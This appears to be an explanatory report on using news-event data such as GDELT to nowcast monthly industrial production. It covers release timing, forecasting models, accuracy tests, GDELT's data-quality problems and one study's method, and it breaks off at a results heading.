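# News-event databases such as GDELT in macroeconomic nowcasting: what the evidence shows

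## Nowcasting monthly activity and testing whether a predictor helps

A nowcast is an estimate of an economic figure for the current or just-ended period, made before the official release. Economists need nowcasts because official statistics on output arrive late. A common target is industrial production, an official monthly index of the output volume of factories, mines and utilities. It covers only part of the economy, but it is published more often than gross domestic product (GDP) and is used in other estimates. For example, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta uses it in GDPNow, a running estimate of US GDP growth, according to the Federal Reserve's June 2026 performance evaluation, *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization*.

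Forecasters have tried to shorten the wait for official figures by using news coverage. Newspapers appear daily, and GDELT, a free database, codes world news every 15 minutes. A news indicator is any time series computed from such coverage. Whether it improves a forecast depends on what else the forecaster knows that day, which changes almost weekly.

### A calendar for September 2026

The table follows one month of US industrial production. Its official dates and first figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), the monthly release of 16 October. The dates of the regional surveys come from two dpa-AFX wire reports, *New York Manufacturing Index Pulls Back Sharply But Remains Positive* (2026) and *Philly Fed Index Pulls Back Much Less Than Expected In September* (2026). The figures for 17 November come from webindia123's *US industrial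 production declines 0.4 pc in October* (2026).

| Date | What became available | Latest month with an official figure |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 September | Share, bond and commodity prices each trading day; news articles every day | July |
| 15 September | New York Fed survey of factories for September | July |
| 17 September | Philadelphia Fed survey of factories for September | July |
| 18 September | First official figure for August: 0.0% | August |
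| 1 October | National survey of purchasing managers for September | August |
| 16 October | First official figure for September: +0.7%; August revised to +0.1% | September |
| 17 November | Second estimate for September: still +0.7%; first figure for October: −0.4% | October |
| 24 November | Annual revision of the whole index | October |
| 16 December | Third estimate for September, the first with quarterly source data | November |
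| 15 March 2027 | Sixth and last regular monthly estimate for September | February |

The first official figure is partly a nowcast, because on the release date the Federal Reserve has about 78% of its source data, measured by value added, and estimates the rest. The share of data available rises to 86% a month later and to 98% by the fifth estimate. Over 1987–2025, the average absolute difference between the first and fourth estimates of monthly growth was 0.24 percentage point. The two estimates had the same direction in about 85% of months.

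September also shows how factory surveys can diverge from the target. Both regional indexes fell that month, but industrial production rose 0.7%. Manufacturing grew only 0.3%, while utilities, which make up about an eighth of the index, grew 3.5% and contributed roughly 0.4 point, more than half the total increase. In October, utilities pulled the index down, and total output fell 0.4% even though manufacturing rose 0.3%. Even a perfect predictor of manufacturing would have missed much of both movements.

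The annual revision changes more than the latest months. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), the annual revision of November, raised growth in 2023 and 2024 by an average of half a point a year and lowered growth in 2025 by half a point. Output in October 2026 was still 3.6% above its level at the end of 2022, but the path between the two dates changed. Chinn (2026), in *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant*, put the rise since January 2025 at 1.9%, down from 3.3%. A vintage is a series as it stood on a given date. Testing a forecasting method on the December 2026 vintage therefore uses a history that forecasters did not have in October.

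The wait is longer in Europe. *Back to the Present* (Cascaldi-Garcia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) lists the average publication lag, the time from the end of a period to the official release, for 58 series. It was 45 days for euro-area industrial production and 38 for Germany's. Eurostat's *Industrial production up by 0.2% in the euro area* (2026) gave the first September figure on 16 November, a month after the American one. According to trend.at's *Industrieproduktion im Euroraum steigt leicht* (2026), economists polled by Reuters had expected a monthly rise of 0.3%, close to the reported 0.2%, but their forecast of a 0.2% annual fall was far from the reported 1.5%.

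Official data can also be delayed. The US industrial production figure for September 2025 appeared only in December, and RTTNews' *U.S. Industrial Production Edges Slightly Higher In September* (2025) called it a "long-delayed report". The October and November figures came out together on 23 December, after a delay that Haver Analytics' *U.S. Industrial Production Fell in October and Recovered in November* (2025) attributed to the federal government shutdown. The national purchasing managers' survey for September had come out on 1 October (Textile World, *September 2025 ISM Manufacturing PMI 49.1*, 2025). For two months, forecasters had mostly private surveys, prices and news to work with.

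### Hard data, survey data and news

Hard data measure activity itself, such as output or sales. Survey data, which many economists call soft data, record what firms and households say about it. The hours that factory staff worked count as hard data even though they come from a government survey of employers, because they are a measured quantity. They also supply the data for 44% of the US index from the first estimate onward, so a forecaster who has the month's hours already has much of the information used to calculate the index.

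Survey data are available quickly because the questions are easy to answer. The Philadelphia Fed collected answers for its August *Manufacturing Business Outlook Survey* (2026) between 10 and 17 August. In the euro area, the flash (preliminary) purchasing managers' index comes out about seven days before the end of the month it describes, and about 52 days before industrial production data.

These surveys are fast but less precise. Most ask firms only whether business went up or down, not by how much, and the index reflects the balance of answers. Surveys of different panels can also give conflicting results. For September 2025, the Institute for Supply Management's index was 49.1, where a reading under 50 means contraction, while S&P Global's index was 52.0. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Philadelphia Fed Factory Index Strengthens in September* (2025) reported that the Philadelphia index had risen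 from −0.3 to 23.2, against an expected 3.0. The first official figure for that month was a rise of 0.1%.

News could provide information earlier than hard data, since articles about a plant closure appear weeks before the output figures. It is only slightly faster than surveys, but it could add more frequent information because it is published daily, whereas responses to the Philadelphia questionnaire don't reflect events after 17 August. News also covers subjects that no standard questionnaire includes, such as a blocked shipping route or a new epidemic.

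However, newspaper coverage is not a designed sample of the economy. In *Forecasting with Economic News*, Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2022) describe a choice between accurate official statistics that arrive late and less accurate indicators that are available immediately, and they expect the indicators to complement the statistics. In their US forecasts, news sentiment helped at longer horizons, but official releases carried most of the predictive power for the current or just-ended period for nearly all variables. The case for using news is therefore weakest at the horizon nowcasters care about most, at least where official data arrive on time.

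### From daily news to a monthly forecast

Most studies start from a regression of this form:

yₜ = a + b·yₜ₋₁ + c·xₜ + d·nₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is growth in industrial production in month t, yₜ₋₁ is growth the month before (the lag), x stands for other indicators such as surveys, n is the news indicator, and e is the error. The coefficient d measures what news adds after controlling for the lag and the other indicators. Leaving out x makes news look more useful, because d then also reflects information that was in the surveys.

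On 15 September 2026, growth in August was still unpublished, so a forecaster using this equation for September had to replace yₜ₋₁ with a forecast or use July's growth instead. The news series covered only half of September. Forecasters usually combine data with such uneven coverage in one of three ways.

Bridge equations work in two steps. The forecaster first projects each indicator to the end of the month, usually from its own past values, and takes the monthly average. The forecaster then enters that average in an ordinary regression. If news tone (a score for how positive or negative the text is) were available through 15 September, the forecaster would project the remaining fifteen days and enter the September mean as n. The method is easy to inspect and works with short samples, but it gives every day equal weight, and any error in the projected days passes into the nowcast.

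Mixed-data sampling, or MIDAS, keeps the daily values and estimates how much weight each should get. A monthly sample is too small to estimate sixty separate coefficients for sixty daily values, so the weights follow a curve with very few parameters. In one common choice, the weight on the value k days back is proportional to exp(θ₁k + θ₂k²). The forecaster then estimates only θ₁, θ₂ and one overall slope, and recent days can count for more than old ones if that fits the data better. The forecaster doesn't have to project missing days but does need a separate regression for each date in the month, and a badly chosen curve will distort the weights. When the gap in frequency is small, as between monthly and quarterly data, many forecasters drop the curve and estimate each coefficient freely.

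A dynamic factor model treats all the series as noisy measures of a few hidden common factors. With one factor, each indicator i follows xᵢₜ = λᵢfₜ + uᵢₜ, and the factor follows fₜ = φfₜ₋₁ + vₜ, where λᵢ is the indicator's sensitivity to the factor and u and v are errors. An algorithm called the Kalman filter estimates the factor from whatever data are available that day, so it can handle gaps at the end of the sample. Each new release moves the nowcast in proportion to its surprise, the difference between the published value and the model's prediction of it.

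This shows which data matter. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues built such a model to nowcast GDP in the euro area and its three largest economies, and found that survey releases typically moved the nowcast much more than hard data did. This might have been partly because surveys arrive first, so they reran the model with hard data arriving on a schedule like the American one. Surveys still produced most of the revisions. They left out daily and weekly series such as financial prices, citing earlier work in which those had not improved the nowcast. This suggests that daily frequency alone is a weak reason to add news data.

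### Four levels of testing

In-sample fit is the easiest standard to meet. The researcher estimates the regression on the full history and checks how closely it follows that history. Adding a variable to a least-squares regression never worsens this fit, even if the variable is random noise.

An out-of-sample test uses periods that were not used to build or fit the model. Typically the researcher estimates the model on data through some month, forecasts the next month, records the error, adds that month to the sample and repeats. The test penalises a useless variable because its estimated coefficient is never exactly zero and adds noise to each forecast.

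A pseudo-real-time test also respects release dates, so a forecast made in mid-September may use July's output but not August's, but it takes its figures from today's revised series. A real-time test uses only the data vintages that existed on each forecast date. For August 2026, that means growth of 0.0% for a forecast made on 1 October and 0.1% for one made on 20 October. Statisticians also estimate the seasonal adjustments in revised series from later data, so the revised figures contain information that was not available on the forecast date. Researchers have little excuse for skipping the real-time test for US industrial production, since the Federal Reserve publishes the revision history of the total index back to 1972.

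The strictest test is to make the forecasts before the outcome exists. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* Such models may have memorised past figures from their training text, and no choice of data vintage would remove that problem in a test on historical data.

### Measuring the gain

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared forecast error. Relative RMSE is the news-based model's RMSE divided by that of a benchmark forecast made without news data. A value below 1 means the news-based model was more accurate.

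The first official figures for September and October 2026 were +0.7% and −0.4%. A simple benchmark that repeats the last published growth rate forecasts 0.0 and +0.7, so its errors are 0.7 and −1.1 and its RMSE is 0.92. If a model with news had forecast +0.4 and −0.1, its errors would be 0.3 and −0.3, its RMSE 0.30 and its relative RMSE 0.33. But forecasting zero for both months gives an RMSE of 0.57, which is 38% lower than the first benchmark's even though the forecast uses no information. Measured against the zero forecast, the news model's relative RMSE is 0.53. A relative RMSE therefore means little unless the reader knows which benchmark was used. Some studies report mean squared error without taking the root, which makes gains look larger. For example, a 10% cut in RMSE is a 19% cut in mean squared error.

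Two months are too few to show that a predictor helps. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test in 1995 for judging how many months are enough. It uses the difference gₜ, which is the benchmark's squared error in month t minus the model's. The test statistic is the average of gₜ divided by the standard error of that average, with an allowance for correlation between neighbouring months. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above about 1.96 would be unusual.

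A hypothetical but realistic example shows how much data this test needs. Suppose the benchmark's mean squared error is 0.50 and the model's is 0.45, a relative RMSE of 0.95. Suppose also that g has a standard deviation of 0.4 and no correlation over time. After 60 months the statistic is 0.05 ÷ (0.4/√60), or 0.97, well below the 1.96 needed for significance. Reaching 1.96 would take 246 months, more than twenty years. Many news datasets are shorter than that, so an insignificant result often means only that the sample was too small to tell.

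The Diebold-Mariano test is unreliable with standard critical values when one model contains the other, which is normally the case here because setting d to zero in the regression above gives the benchmark. If news has no predictive value, the two models differ only by the noise from estimating d. The larger model should then have the larger error on average, and the test statistic no longer follows the normal distribution. The standard critical values therefore make it too hard to conclude that news helps.

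In 2007, Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction that adds back the estimated error due to the extra noise, measured as the average squared gap between the two forecasts. Suppose the benchmark's mean squared error is 0.50, that of the larger model, which includes news, is 0.51, and the average squared gap is 0.04. The adjusted difference is 0.50 − 0.51 + 0.04 = 0.03, which favours the news model and can be statistically significant even though that model's forecasts were slightly less accurate. This can happen because Clark-West tests whether the predictor contains information that a forecaster with unlimited data could use, while relative RMSE measures whether this model, with the data it had, was more accurate. Someone deciding whether to adopt a news indicator needs to know both.

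Many papers offer a weaker kind of evidence, Granger causality. As Clive Granger defined it in 1969, one series Granger-causes another if its past helps to predict the other beyond what the other's own past predicts. The definition is about prediction, but researchers usually test it in-sample, by fitting one regression to the whole history and checking whether the coefficients on past news differ from zero. The regression uses months that a forecaster would not yet have seen, usually with revised figures, and the basic two-variable version leaves out surveys. The effect can also be real but tiny. In 300 months of data, a single lag of news with a t-statistic of 2.5 passes the test, yet including it reduces the typical in-sample error by only about 1%. Out of sample, estimation noise or a modest change in the relationship over time can easily cancel that gain.

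## How news coverage becomes a monthly series

The news indicator n in the regression above is one number per month, but it may summarise millions of articles. Researchers have to decide which articles to count, how to score them and what to divide by, and different choices can produce very different series from the same articles.

### GDELT's versions

GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, came out of political science. Kalev Leetaru and Philip Schrodt presented it to the International Studies Association in April 2013, with events going back to 1979, and much of the early research using it was about protest and war. Its event table has one row per event, while the Global Knowledge Graph (GKG) has one row per article. Both have an older version updated daily and a newer one updated every 15 minutes. The GDELT Project's *Querying, Analyzing and Downloading* is the source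 for these versions and for the GKG's 2013 start date below, and its *The Datasets of GDELT as of February 2016* (2016) is the source for the other start dates and the language counts.

| Table | Earliest data | Updates | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events 1.0 | January 1979 | Daily | English, with a hand-translated selection from other languages |
| GKG 1.0 | 1 April 2013 | Daily | No machine-translated news |
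| Events 2.0 and GKG 2.0 | February 2015 | Every 15 minutes | Machine translation of all monitored news in 65 languages, with hand-translated samples from 35 more |

In 2016 the GDELT Project promised to extend both 2.0 tables back to 1979 by that autumn. Three years later, the tables available to analysts at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) still went back only to February 2015. By the end of November 2026 the newer GKG therefore covered about 140 full months, far short of the 246 that the hypothetical predictor in the previous section needed for significance. Researchers can lengthen the sample by joining the old and new versions, but for a country like Germany or Italy the join falls at the same point where GDELT began translating most of the local press.

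### Events: who did what to whom

The event table uses the CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations) coding scheme. Software identifies an actor, an action and a target in the text and gives the action one of more than 300 codes, grouped under twenty headings such as "demand", "reduce relations" and "fight". In an example from the ONS, the row for 2 p.m. on 1 February 2019 lists the UK as the first actor, the EU as the second, and "express intent to cooperate" as the action. It also records 120 articles, an average tone of 2.4 and a Goldstein score of 3.0.

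The political scientist Joshua Goldstein published the scale behind that last number in 1992. It rates types of event from −10 for a military attack to +10 for the most cooperative acts. GDELT takes the score from the event code alone, so a protest by ten people gets the same score as a protest by 10,000. A monthly average can also hide an outbreak of fighting in a busy month of diplomacy, since ten statements of intent at +3 and one attack at −10 average +1.8.

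The article count and tone cover only the 15-minute update in which GDELT first recorded the event. Measuring how much attention an event eventually received requires a separate mentions table, which has a row with a confidence score for every later article.

GDELT's files group events by the day they happened up to 31 March 2013, and by the day GDELT found them in the news from 1 April 2013. The GDELT Project says over 97% of events are reported within 24 hours, so the two dates rarely differ by much. However, an older monthly file can still contain events that nobody had reported by the end of that month. Including those events in a real-time test would be leakage, meaning the forecast would use information from after the forecast date.

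CAMEO is poorly suited to tracking industrial production. It has codes for actions between governments or organised groups, such as sanctions, aid and strikes, but it has no code for falling orders and doesn't capture industrial accidents. The GKG is the more suitable source for most economic forecasting.

### Articles: themes, places, tone and emotions

A GKG row lists the people, organisations, places and themes that GDELT's software found in one article, along with several kinds of emotion score. Zocca (2020) reproduces much of the official codebook in *gdelt-0.1.0.0*, a software library for reading the files. According to the codebook, each row's date is the publication date, even when the article discusses the past. A story published on 18 September 2026 about August's factory output therefore counts towards September. This means a news indicator partly measures the press reaction to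 official statistics that the forecaster already has.

Themes are labels such as AUSTERITY that the software attaches when it finds certain words or phrases. The ONS could not find a complete list of themes. The longest list it found had over 2,500, about 2,200 of them from a World Bank taxonomy. The software also extracts every place name it can. The codebook describes this as a deliberately aggressive setting that may produce more false matches.

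GDELT's tone is the percentage of positive words in an article minus the percentage of negative words. A 500-word article with 12 positive and 20 negative words scores 2.4 − 4.0 = −1.6. The scale runs from −100 to 100, but most articles fall between −10 and 10. GDELT translates non-English articles into English before calculating their tone.

The finer emotion scores come from GCAM (Global Content Analysis Measures), which compares each article with dozens of existing dictionaries. For most dictionaries, it counts the matching words. A sample record from the ONS describes a 969-word article and includes the entry c12.1:56, which means that 56 words, or 5.8%, belong to category 1 of dictionary 12. Other dictionaries give each word a rating, and GCAM reports the average.

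*Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (Klimin, 2026) lists the dictionaries used in GDELT's Global Content Analysis Measures (GCAM). They include the Loughran-McDonald list for financial texts and one for central-bank reports, but also a dictionary of attitudes to forests and the 1911 edition of Roget's Thesaurus, which alone supplies 1,042 categories. GCAM had about 2,300 measures at its launch in 2015. If none of them were related to industrial production and a researcher tested each separately at the 5% level, about 115 would still look significant.

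### From articles to one number

To produce a September figure for German manufacturing, a researcher usually starts by keeping only the articles with relevant themes. A short list of themes gives few articles and a noisy series, while a long one brings in stories that have little to do with factories. Some researchers add a neural network to filter out irrelevant articles.

Next, the researcher has to decide which articles to assign to Germany. The GKG lists every place named in the text, so a report on a German carmaker's plant in Hungary is tagged with both countries. The researcher can accept any article that mentions Germany, only those that mention it more often than any other country, or only those from German publishers. The country codes are also easy to misread, because GDELT uses an old US government standard in which GM is Germany, CH is China and AU is Austria.

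The GKG also contains duplicates, so an agency story carried by 300 websites can have 300 rows. Klimin downloaded the pages behind a sample of GKG records from 2020 to 2025 and got 231,079 usable English articles, of which 33,218, or 14%, were exact copies of others. Whether to delete copies depends on the purpose. Copies help measure how widely a story spread, but in an average of tone they count one journalist's wording 300 times. The GKG doesn't include the article text, so researchers who want to delete copies have to compare titles or fetch the pages again.

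The researcher then averages the tone or emotion scores of the remaining articles over each month. To measure volume, the researcher instead divides the number of these articles by the number of all articles in that month.

The division matters because GDELT keeps growing. Its compressed monthly event file grew from 11 MB in January 2006 to 103 MB in March 2013. In the invented example below, the only change is that GDELT adds fifty sources.

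| | All articles | Articles on factory closures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, 200 sources | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| February, the same 200 sources | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| February, 50 new sources | 50,000 | 500 | 1.0% |
| February, all 250 sources | 150,000 | 1,500 | 1.0% |

The raw count rises by 50%, which could look like the start of a recession, but the share stays at 1.0%. GDELT provides files of monthly totals for calculating such shares, but only for the 1.0 event table. Users of the 2.0 tables have to calculate the totals themselves from the 15-minute files.

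The example works perfectly only because the new sources devote the same share of their articles to closures as the old ones do. If the new sources were music radio stations with 50 closure stories among their 50,000 articles, February would have 1,050 closure stories out of 150,000. The share would fall to 0.7% even though no newspaper had changed its coverage.

In 2014, after Leetaru had measured protest around the world as a share of all GDELT events, the political scientist Jay Ulfelder argued that dividing by the total may not account for changes in the kind of media that GDELT covers. Radio stations are a realistic example. Klimin (2026) found in *ReGKG-2025* that a single US radio company, iHeart, accounted for 6% of English-stream GKG records in three weeks of June and July 2025. The ten most frequent of 12,459 sources supplied 15% of the records. It is safer to calculate the share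 within each source and then average over a fixed list of sources.

### Fixed newspapers, economic word lists and topic models

The best-known news index in economics, the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, uses the safer method of tracking a fixed set of newspapers, so new websites don't affect it. Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built the US index from ten large newspapers. They count articles that contain "economic" or "economy", "uncertain" or "uncertainty", and at least one policy term such as "Congress", "deficit" or "Federal Reserve". They divide each paper's count by the total number of articles it published that month and rescale the result so that every paper has the same variability. They then average across papers and set the mean for 1985–2009 to 100.

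The index measures only how often a combination of words appears, so an article about uncertainty fading would count the same as one about uncertainty rising. To see how much this mattered, Baker, Bloom and Davis had people read about 12,000 articles and built a second index from their judgements. In quarterly data, the two indexes had a correlation of 0.86. As far as the literature on GDELT's data quality shows, nobody has published a comparable human check of a monthly economic indicator built from GDELT.

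The San Francisco Fed's Daily News Sentiment Index measures the tone of economic and financial news. Adam Shapiro, Moritz Sudhof and Daniel Wilson developed its method on articles from 16 US newspapers, starting in 1980, and the published index now uses 24. Like GDELT's tone score, the index depends on positive and negative words. But its word list combines general and financial dictionaries with one the researchers made for economic news, and the program allows for negation, so "not good" doesn't count as positive. They chose the method by comparing several candidates with human ratings of 800 articles.

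A general-purpose word list can give a misleading measure of tone in economic text. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald used one from Harvard to count negative words in company filings. They found that almost three quarters of the words counted, such as "tax", "cost" and "liability", are not usually negative in finance. GDELT has not published the software behind its tone score, so outsiders can't check how it treats such words. GCAM includes Loughran and McDonald's own list, which makes it a more obvious starting point for economic work than the main tone score.

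The San Francisco index also uses a statistical adjustment to remove each newspaper's typical level of sentiment before averaging, so adding a newspaper with more negative coverage doesn't by itself lower the index. The daily figure is a weighted average of recent days in which older articles count for less.

Unlike both of these methods, topic models don't need words chosen in advance. In the most common one, latent Dirichlet allocation, the researcher chooses only the number of topics, say 80. The algorithm treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words, and it looks for the mixtures that best explain which words occur together. The researcher then labels each topic by reading its most probable words. A topic that gives high probability to "plant", "steel" and "orders" might be labeled "manufacturing". The value of the manufacturing series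 for a month is the topic's average share across all of that month's articles. If there were only two articles, one 60% manufacturing and the other 20%, the value would be 40%.

A topic's share of coverage doesn't show whether the news is good or bad, since newspapers write about steel in both booms and slumps. Many studies therefore combine it with a measure of tone. If researchers fit the topic model to the whole archive, the topics for 2008 depend partly on words from 2020, and a pandemic topic can exist years before the pandemic. Refitting the model at each forecast date avoids this, but it is slow and can change what the topics mean. More recent work replaces word lists and topics with transformer language models that score whole sentences.

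### What GDELT gets wrong

Most checks of GDELT concern the event table. Wei Wang, Ryan Kennedy, David Lazer and Naren Ramakrishnan compared automated event databases in *Growing Pains for Global Monitoring of Societal Events* (*Science*, 2016). They followed the links in the records, read the articles and removed duplicates. Only 21% of the GDELT records with a working link matched an event of the type they were looking for, according to Klimin's review of the literature. The review also covers a 2025 assessment by Hong, Fu, Zhang and Pan, who put accuracy across the event table's main fields at about 55% and redundancy at about 20%.

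Wang and colleagues also found that the databases agreed poorly with one another. One of them was ICEWS, the Integrated Conflict Early Warning System, which the US Defense Department funded. Michael Ward and colleagues had compared ICEWS with GDELT in 2013 and concluded that GDELT greatly overstated the number of events, while ICEWS missed some. Disagreement alone doesn't show which database is wrong, so the 21% figure, which comes from people reading the articles, is more damaging.

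These results don't carry over directly to the GKG, where a row only has to describe an article. There is little evidence on the GKG's accuracy. Sonja Tilly, Markus Ebner and Giacomo Livan examined 100 random articles in 2021 and found that GDELT tended to assign themes even when none were present. Some country codes in the location data were also wrong from 19 February to 1 March 2015, at the start of the newer GKG, according to the codebook that Zocca reproduces.

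Klimin wrote a program that imitates the GKG from its public documentation, then compared its output for 193,550 English articles with GDELT's own. The two agreed only moderately, scoring 0.62 for themes and 0.65 for places on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and extra items. Tone differed by 1.79 points for a typical article. These figures aren't error rates, because disagreement can come from a mistake in either program or from changes to the web page after GDELT processed it. But they suggest that a good deal of a GKG row's content depends on undocumented details of the software.

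Agreement was lower for translated articles and lowest for German, where the concordance for tone was 0.45, compared with 0.75 for English. Klimin used a different translation program from GDELT's and only 500 articles per language, so some of the gap may come from the study's method rather than from GDELT. The gap is still a reason to be cautious about using GDELT tone to predict German output.

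### Errors that average out

Random errors in individual articles mostly average out in a monthly mean. In Klimin's sample, the standard deviation of tone across articles was 3.9, so the mean of 40,000 unrelated articles has a standard error of 3.9/√40,000, or about 0.02. With 400 articles, a plausible number for one industry in one country, the standard error is about 0.2. If those 400 articles are 100 stories that each appeared four times, it is 0.39. For comparison, the mean tone of all English-stream GKG records was −0.68 in the week of 7 June 2025 and −0.66 in the week of 2 July. Narrow series probably move more than that, but for many of them a large part of the monthly movement may be noise. This noise biases the estimated coefficient d towards zero, so the indicator looks less useful than the underlying coverage is.

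Constant errors do not average out, but they do little harm. If the software wrongly labels about 3% of unrelated articles as manufacturing news every month, the measured share of manufacturing news is too high by roughly the same amount throughout, and the regression's intercept absorbs the error.

Errors are damaging when they change over time. New sources can cause such errors, as in the radio example, and so can events. If a word list counts "strike" as labour unrest, measured unrest will rise sharply when a war begins, because of reports of military strikes. Counting "depression" as an economic term may distort the series every hurricane season, when reports mention tropical depressions. Adding more articles won't help, because the error is in the same direction in all of them.

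Extreme values can also distort totals of numbers extracted from the text. The ONS's sample record describes an article about Storm Desmond, which killed three people in Britain in December 2015 and destroyed thousands of homes. GDELT recorded 60 million people affected, close to the country's whole population. In a monthly total of people affected, that one record would outweigh nearly everything else.

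### Gaps and later changes

The largest recent gap in the GKG files ran from 18:00 on 14 June to 02:00 on 2 July 2025, with 1,665 consecutive 15-minute updates missing. Klimin suspects a Google Cloud failure two days before the gap began, but GDELT has not documented the cause. June lost 54% of its updates, so a raw count for that month is roughly half what it should be. An average for June describes only the first two weeks, before the Middle East ceasefire news of 24 June. A monthly regression across 2025 that does not treat June separately therefore contains a data error.

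Smaller gaps are more common. Klimin tried to fetch 432 GKG files from scheduled times between 2020 and 2025, and 11 were unavailable. Excluding the three that fell in the long outage, 8 of 429 were missing, or about 2%. Scattered losses of that size can have little effect on shares and averages.

Researchers can't simply fill the June gap from web archives. Klimin recovered 281,620 articles this way, about 14% of what GDELT would probably have recorded. Their average tone was −0.64, close to that of the surrounding weeks, but the archives had a different mix of publishers. GDELT's own records, weighted to the same mix, averaged about −0.95, so the recovered articles were 0.3 points too positive. That is fifteen times the difference between the two ordinary weeks above. In a test on an intact week, the shift was 0.7 points, so there is no standard correction.

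Past records can also change. The GDELT Project describes GKG 1.0 as an "alpha" release that may change as its algorithms develop. For the newer GKG, the project has promised a stable file format, which doesn't guarantee that the software will stay the same. It has also added dictionaries since the launch, including the one described in its *Extended Moral Foundation Dictionary (eMFD) Added to GCAM*, so some emotion series may start later than others. In March 2016, it reprocessed a special GKG collection of academic literature on Africa and the Middle East, adding documents missing from the original release.

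Some evidence suggests that the main feed has been fairly stable. Klimin compared GDELT's word counts with the imitation program's month by month, and found that the discrepancy rose from 42% to 47% in mid-2021 and later fell to 40%. Among articles whose title and length still matched GDELT's record, the discrepancy stayed at about 28% throughout. This points to edited web pages more than to a change in GDELT's software, although selecting articles of similar length would reduce the discrepancy anyway.

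A forecaster who wants true vintages of GDELT has to save the files as they appear. Each GKG row records the time of its 15-minute update, typically about two hours after publication, which is precise enough for a monthly nowcast. Rescoring the original articles later is much harder. In October 2026, Klimin could retrieve a usable article from only 27% of the web addresses he tried from 2020, compared with 43% of those from 2025.

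## GDELT emotions and themes as predictors of industrial production

An early attempt to predict economic indicators with GDELT used the event table. In 2017 Mohammed Elshendy and Andrea Fronzetti Colladon, of the University of Rome Tor Vergata, published a study of the ten largest economies in the European Union. Its targets were GDP per capita, business confidence and consumer confidence, according to the GDELT Project's *Big Data Analysis Of Economic News* (2017).

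According to the abstract in the GDELT Project's *IJEBM*, the researchers linked the places and countries involved in economic events, such as business agreements, into three networks that also drew on the tone and Goldstein scores of the coverage. Two of the useful predictors describe a country's position in a network. One is the fluctuation in its betweenness centrality, which measures how often the country lies on the shortest path between two others. The other is network constraint, which is high when a country's partners mostly deal with one another as well. The number of articles and their tone were also useful predictors.

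Elshendy and Fronzetti Colladon tested whether adding these measures improved models that used only economic or demographic indices. They found more predictive power, but their abstract includes no out-of-sample test or forecast errors. The targets also limit what the result means for nowcasting, because confidence indices are survey data that forecasters already get early, and GDP per capita isn't a monthly series.

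### From articles to 630 scores

In *Macroeconomic forecasting through news, emotions and narrative*, Tilly, Ebner and Livan (2020) forecast monthly growth in industrial production and tested their forecasts out of sample. They used GKG data from March 2015 to June 2020 (64 months) for the US, the UK, Germany, Norway, Poland, Turkey, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Mexico. The results below come from their 2021 revision.

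They began with articles whose GDELT themes matched the keyword "economic growth". Because GDELT often assigned themes that didn't fit, they added a second filter. They looked up 1,000 random articles at their original web addresses, marked each one as relevant or irrelevant, and trained a neural network to reproduce those judgements. The network was a bidirectional long short-term memory network (Bi-LSTM), which processes a sequence both forwards and backwards. Its input was only the list of GDELT's theme labels for each article, in the order in which they occurred, without the article's text.

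In tests on labelled articles held back from training, 89% of the articles the network accepted were relevant, and it accepted 94% of the relevant ones. A random forest, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, reached 83% and 91% on the same measures, so most of the filter's success doesn't depend on the neural network.

The country filter was much looser. Tilly and colleagues reasoned that news about a country's trading partners also matters, so they built one global dataset covering all ten countries and used it for the US, the UK, Germany, Japan, Brazil and Mexico. For Poland, Norway and Turkey, they used news about Western Europe, and South Korea's dataset included news about China. The German and Mexican news indicators therefore start from the same articles and differ only because a later step fits them to each country's output.

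The researchers used 330 scores from four of the GCAM dictionaries as well as average tone. WordNet-Affect supplied 280 of the scores, each a count of words for a feeling, such as joy, fear or world-weariness. The others were 32 scores from a graded list of positive and negative words, 12 from an index of happiness in different languages, and six from Loughran and McDonald's financial list. For each score and for average tone, the researchers calculated the monthly mean and standard deviation across articles. Adding the number of articles and the number of words brought the total to 664 series. They dropped the series that contained only zeros, converted the remaining 630 to monthly changes, and rescaled these to have the same mean and variance.

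### How partial least squares makes a factor

A regression cannot estimate 630 separate coefficients from 64 months of data, so the researchers had to compress the scores into a few factors. Principal component analysis, the most common method, finds the combinations that capture most of the variation in the predictors, without using the target. Partial least squares finds combinations that move with the target.

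Tilly and colleagues first regressed output growth on its own lag, the price of crude oil and the Baltic dry index, which tracks the cost of shipping bulk cargo such as ore and grain. They kept the residuals e, the part of growth that this regression left unexplained. Partial least squares then gives each emotion score xⱼ a weight proportional to its covariance with the residuals, and adds up the weighted scores:

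wⱼ ∝ cov(xⱼ, e),  t₁ = Σ wⱼxⱼ

Suppose the residuals in three months are +1, 0 and −1, the "joy" score is +1, 0 and −1, and the "anger" score is 0, +1 and −1. Multiplying each score by the residuals month by month and adding up the results gives a weight of 2 for joy and 1 for anger. The first factor is the weighted sum of the two scores, which is 2, 1 and −3 in the three months. To get the second factor, the algorithm removes from each score the part that the first factor explains and repeats the calculation on what is left.

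The researchers kept three factors per country because cross-validation errors were larger with four or more. For US industrial production, the three factors explained 78% of the variation. However, the method produces a close fit with almost any large set of predictors. With 630 unrelated series of random numbers over 63 months, the first factor alone would typically explain about 90%. GDELT's scores overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 630 independent series, but the 78% still isn't evidence that news predicts output.

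The final model is a regression of this month's output growth on the previous month's output growth, oil price, Baltic dry index and three news factors. To forecast US output growth for September 2026, a forecaster using this model would have had to wait until 18 September for August's output figure and then combine it with August's news. The model does not use the news of 1–18 September or the two regional factory surveys published by then. In Germany, where the output figure takes about 38 days to appear, the forecaster would have had to wait until October to forecast September's growth from August's news. The test therefore makes almost no use of the speed of news coverage, which is its main attraction.

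### Results for ten countries

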